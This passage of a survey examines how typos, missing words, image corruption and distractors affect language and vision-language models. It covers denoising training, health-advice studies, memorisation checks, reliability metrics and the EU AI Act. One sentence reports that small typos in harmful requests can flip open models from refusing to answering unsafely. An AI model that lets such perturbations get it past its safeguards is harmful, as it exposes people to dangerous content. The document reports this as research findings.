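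The method needs a lot of computation. Training takes 100 steps of eight tasks each, and the model writes 96 programs per task, or about 77,000 in total. Yang and colleagues suggest running the updates in the background while the existing model serves users. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

### From varied photographs to noisy image tokens

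In 2020, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced AugMix, a method for training image classifiers on altered photographs. It puts copies of a photograph through short random chains of operations, such as rotation and shearing, and blends the results with the original. An extra term in the training objective penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and its blends. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by about 12 points without reducing accuracy on clean images. The method excludes operations that duplicate the test corruptions.

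Two methods from 2026 apply related ideas to vision-language models. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, add noise inside the model instead of to the pixels. During training, the method changes about a tenth of the image tokens, the lists of values z that represent patches of the picture, to

z' = (1 − t)·z + t·e,

where e is Gaussian noise and t is a random strength between 0 and 0.15. It also blanks out about 2% of the tokens, mostly from less important parts of the picture. A small added network must then recover the clean values from the model's middle layers. Developers remove this network after training, so answering a question takes no longer than before.

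*CLEAR* starts from Bagel, a model that can both answer questions about images and generate them, but doesn't use its ability to generate when it answers a question about a blurred picture. *CLEAR* first fine-tunes Bagel on 24,000 examples, half of which show it how to generate a clearer version of the picture before answering. The clearer version goes directly into the model's reasoning in compressed form, without being converted to pixels and back. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, so the model learns to generate whatever detail helps it answer.

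The table's scores for latent denoising are averages over ten tests and four families of corruption at the highest ImageNet-C severity. The scores for *CLEAR* are averages over six tests under *CLEAR*'s strongest degradation.

| Model and training | Clean | Corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, usual training | 52.4 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, latent denoising | 53.3 | 48.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, usual training | 75.9 | 56.0 | 19.9 |
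| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, latent denoising | 77.7 | 59.0 | 18.7 |
| Bagel | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| Bagel with *CLEAR* | 70.3 | 65.0 | 5.3 |

Latent denoising raised the scores of both LLaVA and Qwen on all ten tests under every family of corruption. But more than half of Qwen's gain on corrupted images also appeared on clean ones, and about 94% of the drop that corruption originally caused in its scores remained. On ChartQA with heavy noise, Qwen scored 26% with latent denoising and 23% with the usual training, compared with 85% on clean charts.

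*CLEAR* reduced the drop by about a quarter. To check whether the generated detail mattered, the researchers replaced it with the same kind of data from the degraded image, and the average score fell from 65.0% to 62.1%. The model generated a clearer version for only 36% of the heavily degraded images, so the loss on those images was about 8 points. It did so for 5% of mildly degraded images, which keeps the extra computing time low when image quality is good.

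Cleaning images with a separate restoration program can provide part of the same improvement. On R-Bench, an independently built test of degraded images, Bagel scored 61.6% alone, 65.1% with restored images, and 67.1% with *CLEAR*. This comparison favours *CLEAR*, because its training also made Bagel better at clean images. Giving restored images to a fine-tuned Bagel would be a fairer test.

### Does training on one kind of noise protect against others?

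Developers can rarely predict every kind of noise that users will produce, and protection against one kind often doesn't extend to others. The image classifiers described earlier are the clearest example, since they did little better than chance on types of noise missing from their training. Training on noise even made some networks worse at handling fog.

Tao and colleagues found a similar limit for sentence-embedding models. They trained two copies of BERT on sentence pairs, as described earlier, but for one copy they replaced half of the pairs with a clean sentence and a version of it with wrong characters. This copy did slightly worse on clean text, but with 10% of characters wrong it kept 59% of its clean score, while the other copy kept 52%. The training did not protect against missing words. Training on a mixture of character errors, keyboard slips and missing words protected just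 as well against wrong characters and kept the model's robustness to missing words.

The results for language models were different. Tao and colleagues continued training several of them on text with either wrong characters or missing words. Both kinds of training reduced the divergence that wrong characters caused in the models' next-token probabilities from 0.30 to 0.17, so training on missing words helped with a kind of noise it did not include. This may be because it made the models' predictions less confident, and less confident predictions change less when the input changes. Continuing the training on clean text instead would show whether the improvement required noise.

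Yang and colleagues also report that their test-time training helps with types of noise not used in training, but the evidence is very weak. After they trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on reworded HumanEval descriptions, its score rose from 53.0% to 53.7% with typos and from 54.3% to 56.1% with odd synonyms. These gains amount to one and three tasks out of 164.

Training on distractors seems to carry over to new problems more easily. In GSM-DC, a study of controlled arithmetic problems, Yang and colleagues found that training with strong distractors improved results both on problems like those in the training set and on problems outside its range. The added material was irrelevant context in both cases, so this doesn't show that the training would help with typos. Luo and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, also tested with the same broad types of distractor they used in training.

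Latent denoising provides the best evidence that training can protect models against types of corruption they have not seen. Parikh and colleagues never trained their models on blurred, snowy or compressed pictures, yet scores improved under all four families of corruption. These improvements were small, whereas classifiers trained on a single distortion improved a lot on that distortion but little on others.

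## What does a noise test say about reliability in use?

The case for treating a noise test as evidence of reliability has four steps:

1. People send models noisy inputs.
2. The noise in the test resembles theirs.
3. A model's score on the test therefore predicts how well it will serve them.
4. A model with a good score is therefore more dependable.

Real inputs are certainly noisy. The later steps hold only under conditions that many tests don't meet.

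### How closely does test noise match real noise?

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites a 2004 study in which about 14% of health-related search queries contained typos. Messages to chatbots are usually longer, so a larger share probably contain typos. If the search queries averaged three words, about 5% of their words were mistyped. At that rate, and without autocorrection, 92% of 50-word messages would contain a typo.

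Tests often use much heavier noise than this. Joshi's noise rates for typos range from 10% to 50%. The program also changes 20% to 50% of the letters in each word it picks. In "diabetes", that is two to four letters, while a hurried typist would usually get one wrong.

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) calls earlier test edits "largely theoretical" because researchers chose them to probe a model, not to reproduce what users do. It simulates keyboard slips instead and compares typing with speaking. Typo tests don't cover errors from AI transcription programs, which may rewrite what the user said before the language model receives it. These errors are harder to notice than misspellings because the text is still fluent.

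The same edit also does more harm in a short text, as with the voice commands described earlier. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) studies search systems built on language models. Its queries average 6.0 words in one test set and 17.6 in another, so altering one word changes about 17% of an average query in the first set and 6% in the second. A test with long exam questions may therefore understate the harm to people who type only a few words.

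Some test rewordings may be easier for models than those real users write. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases written by a language model did little harm and sometimes raised the scores of open-weight models. One explanation in the paper is that a language model's paraphrase standardises the wording, which makes the question easier.

Unrealistic noise can therefore make a model look worse or better than it would be in use. The earlier comparisons with errors from Wikipedia and real page captures suggest that simulated noise is sometimes too mild.

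### Two studies of health questions

Joshi's results are some of the better evidence that models can handle noisy inputs. The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model for medical text. All three judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and the GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. The noise consisted of typos, words replaced by sound-alikes, and missing words, each at three rates.

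In the study's headline result, performance was stable (a loss of less than 5% of the original score) or better in 151 of 270 cases, or 56%. But those cases cover only 72 combinations of model, task and noise, each counted three or four times under different measures of performance. The table has one result per combination, and "collapsed" means that the score fell below half of its original value.

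| Noise | Improved | Stable | Worse | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Typos never caused a collapse, even at rates well above those in ordinary typing. All four collapses came from missing words, which can remove facts the answer depends on.

However, the categories can understate how badly a model fails. In a task with two possible answers, a model that fell from 90% accuracy to guessing would still score 50%. This 44% relative drop would not count as a collapse.

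Some of the improvements are also doubtful. In one example, a model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm" (a tumour), but the answer key had "digestive system disease". The model's score rose because noise obscured words that named the disease, such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", and the model then gave the expected answer.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied a task closer to real use, in which models advise patients. They took 61 questions from cancer patients, with case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine kinds of change to each, such as adding typos or making the tone more dramatic. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the questions. They then used the smaller Llama model to label all the replies, including its own, by whether each told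 the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource.

Models can change their advice even without noise, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the variation between runs. The table shows the remaining variation in advice on managing at home, in percentage points. The last column counts patients whom a model newly told to manage at home although clinicians had judged that they needed more care.

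| Change to the message | Advice changed | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Typos often changed the advice but seldom in a clearly harmful way, and the interval around the 1.8 points almost reaches zero. A dramatic tone did about three times as much harm. But a language model did the rewriting and made the cancer messages about 15% longer, so it may have changed more than the tone. Doctors may also respond differently to a frightened patient. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) addresses this by comparing how changes in gender, style and format affect the treatment decisions of models and clinicians.

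In simulated consultations based on 1,333 other cases, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7%. Gourabathina and colleagues take this as a sign that noise does more harm in conversation. But adding exclamation marks, using capital letters and swapping the patient's gender each lowered accuracy by nearly as much. Such different changes are unlikely to have such similar effects, so something else may have differed between the original and altered runs.

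One of the two studies concludes that models are fairly robust and the other that they are brittle, mainly because they measured different things. Sorting abstracts by disease does not require the judgment needed to decide whether a patient can stay at home. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often test models on medical exam questions, while people use them for tasks far removed from exams. A model's good noise score on one medical task is therefore weak evidence that it will be reliable on another. All of the named models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

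Ordinary typos can also affect safety behaviour. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Typos Cause Harm?* that small changes to harmful requests can make open models switch between unsafe answers and refusals.

### What an average can hide

Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on the patient messages did not change, even though models wrongly reduced care more often. To see how this can happen, suppose that 50 patients need a doctor, 50 do not, and a model advises 40 in each group correctly. Noise then makes it tell five more people in each group to stay at home. It is now right about 35 of those who need a doctor and 45 of those who don't. Its accuracy is still 80%, but it wrongly tells 15 people who need a doctor to stay at home, up from 10.

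An average can also hide differences in who is harmed. When messages had extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

A model with a good average can still collapse occasionally. In Joshi's study, the GPT model accounted for 34 of the 38 cases in which noise improved performance, but also for 12 of the 15 collapses. Someone who saw only its average might miss both the improvements and the collapses.

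Most noise tests are too small to rule out very rare failures. If a model answers 1,000 noisy questions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that the strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. To show this by testing alone, a model would have to handle about 300,000 noisy inputs, typical of those in real use, without a dangerous failure.

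### Answering a question the model cannot read

A model may pass a noise test because it has seen the questions before. In *A Trusted Evaluation System for Safe Deployment of Large Language Models*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They turned 12 public datasets into 39,253 multiple-choice questions, many with a passage containing the facts needed for the answer. They then deleted, inserted or replaced words in the passage, or altered the question itself if there was no passage.

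Ye and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes chose the right answer even after they had deleted the whole passage, and they conclude that it had probably memorised those questions. Deleting words still raised its error rate from 40% to 62% across all the datasets.

To identify unsuitable datasets, they propose a relative training index. For each question x, a program alters 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on, until the model's answer changes. If r(x) is the share of words altered at that point, the index for a dataset D is the average:

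RTI(D) = mean of r(x) over all questions x in D.

If the answers to three questions change at 20%, 50% and 80%, the index is 0.5. A high index means that answers stayed the same despite heavy damage, which suggests memorisation. The paper says that a high index makes a dataset less trustworthy, but then suggests removing datasets with a low one. Only the first claim is consistent with how the index works.

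The index ranged from 0.18 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, to 0.67 for Creak, a set of true-or-false claims based on common knowledge. It averaged 0.53 for the four datasets taken from public training or validation data and 0.33 for the eight taken from test data. One would expect this gap if models had trained more on the first four.

A high index can have causes other than memorisation. The program left the answer options intact, and some of the wrong ones were easy to spot. One included the phrase "a axerophthol day", so a model could reject it for its grammar without reading the passage. A model may also correctly label a common-sense claim as true without having seen the dataset, but it can't solve an algebra problem without the numbers. Ye and colleagues describe the index as a relative guide, not proof of memorisation. Testing models on new questions about invented facts would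 be a more direct check.

If a model can answer a question correctly without the passage, its correct answers on a damaged passage don't show that it can read damaged text. Similarly, a model that ignores the picture can look perfectly robust to blur.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

A robustness measure that counts only changed answers can give a perfect score to a model that gets every question wrong. In Ye and colleagues' tests, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, got every question in one common-sense dataset wrong, with or without noise, and its answers never changed. Random guessing would have got some right, so the model probably failed to choose a valid option at all.

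Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency and robustness as distinct parts of an AI agent's reliability, and measure both separately from accuracy. They borrowed the division from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Part of reliability | What it means | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way each time | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | It copes with rewording, tool failures and changed data formats | Accuracy after the change, divided by accuracy before |
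| Predictability | Its confidence shows when it is likely to fail | Its own rating of its confidence after each task |
| Safety | Its failures do limited harm | A language model's check for broken rules |

Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails.

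An agent's stated confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is its ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check.

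Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA test and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

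Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, but most scored close to the maximum for coping with tool failures. Faulty tools did much more harm in AgentNoiseBench, but that benchmark used faults tuned to do damage.

These results show why a noise score doesn't measure reliability as a whole. An agent could keep all its accuracy under noise and still give different answers from one day to the next, or be equally confident when right and when wrong. The results don't directly show how agents handle typos, because the rewordings were paraphrases by GPT-4o. The customer service results are also imprecise, since each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

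How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### When should a model say that it cannot read an input?

Sometimes the most reliable response to a garbled message is to ask what it means. Whether to ask depends on how likely the model is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that a wrong answer does h times as much harm as a right answer does good, and that declining does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above

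h / (1 + h).

If a wrong answer would do as much harm as a right answer would do good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. A model can reasonably guess at a misspelled film title, but if a patient writes "51 mg" and the usual dose is 15 mg, it should ask the patient to confirm. However, a user who has to confirm every typo may give up.

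Tests with an answer key usually mark a refusal as wrong, which discourages this caution. Model A from the second section answered 75 of 100 noisy questions correctly and 25 wrongly. If it had instead declined the 20 most damaged questions and got 72 of the other 80 right, its accuracy would have dropped to 72%, even though its wrong answers would have fallen from 25 to 8. Under a scoring rule that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for a refusal, declining those questions would have raised its score from 50 to 64.

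In the Chinese study, Ye and colleagues added the option "unable to determine" to true-or-false questions and always counted it as wrong. That rule is fair while the question is readable, but "unable to determine" may be the best answer once a program has deleted most of the words. On one such dataset, StrategyQA, deleting words raised ChatGPT's error rate from 30% to 46%, and some of the new errors may have been sensible uses of that option. Joshi's prompt allowed models to decline when they couldn't justify an answer, but the study scored answers to questions about medical notes by their overlap with a reference text, so even a reasonable refusal would have scored badly.

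A model needs good discrimination to decline the right questions, meaning that it must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination was among the abilities that had improved least. A model that is equally confident about a garbled question and a clear one will answer both. Noise tests could check for this by recording confidence along with accuracy and counting refusals separately from errors.

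### What do laws and standards require?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the robustness of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. This seems to cover typing errors. A separate paragraph covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

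Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for robustness. It requires providers to state in the instructions for use how accurate a system is and which accuracy measures they used, but it does not require them to publish a robustness score. A provider could therefore meet this reporting requirement with accuracy on clean inputs alone, although the general duty of robustness would still apply. The article does call on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

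It also says that backup or fail-safe plans can provide robustness. A system that passes unreadable messages to a person might meet that description, even with a mediocre score on an ordinary noise test.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns the duty into yes-or-no checks. One check is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. It requires only evidence of testing, so a provider could pass it by testing with very mild noise.

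The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. One part gives an overview of methods, and another covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. Such a range is easier to define for pixel brightness than for all the ways someone might mistype a sentence.

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The Act came into force in August 2024, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the May 2026 political agreement, explains that the delay is meant to ensure the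 necessary standards are ready before companies have to comply.
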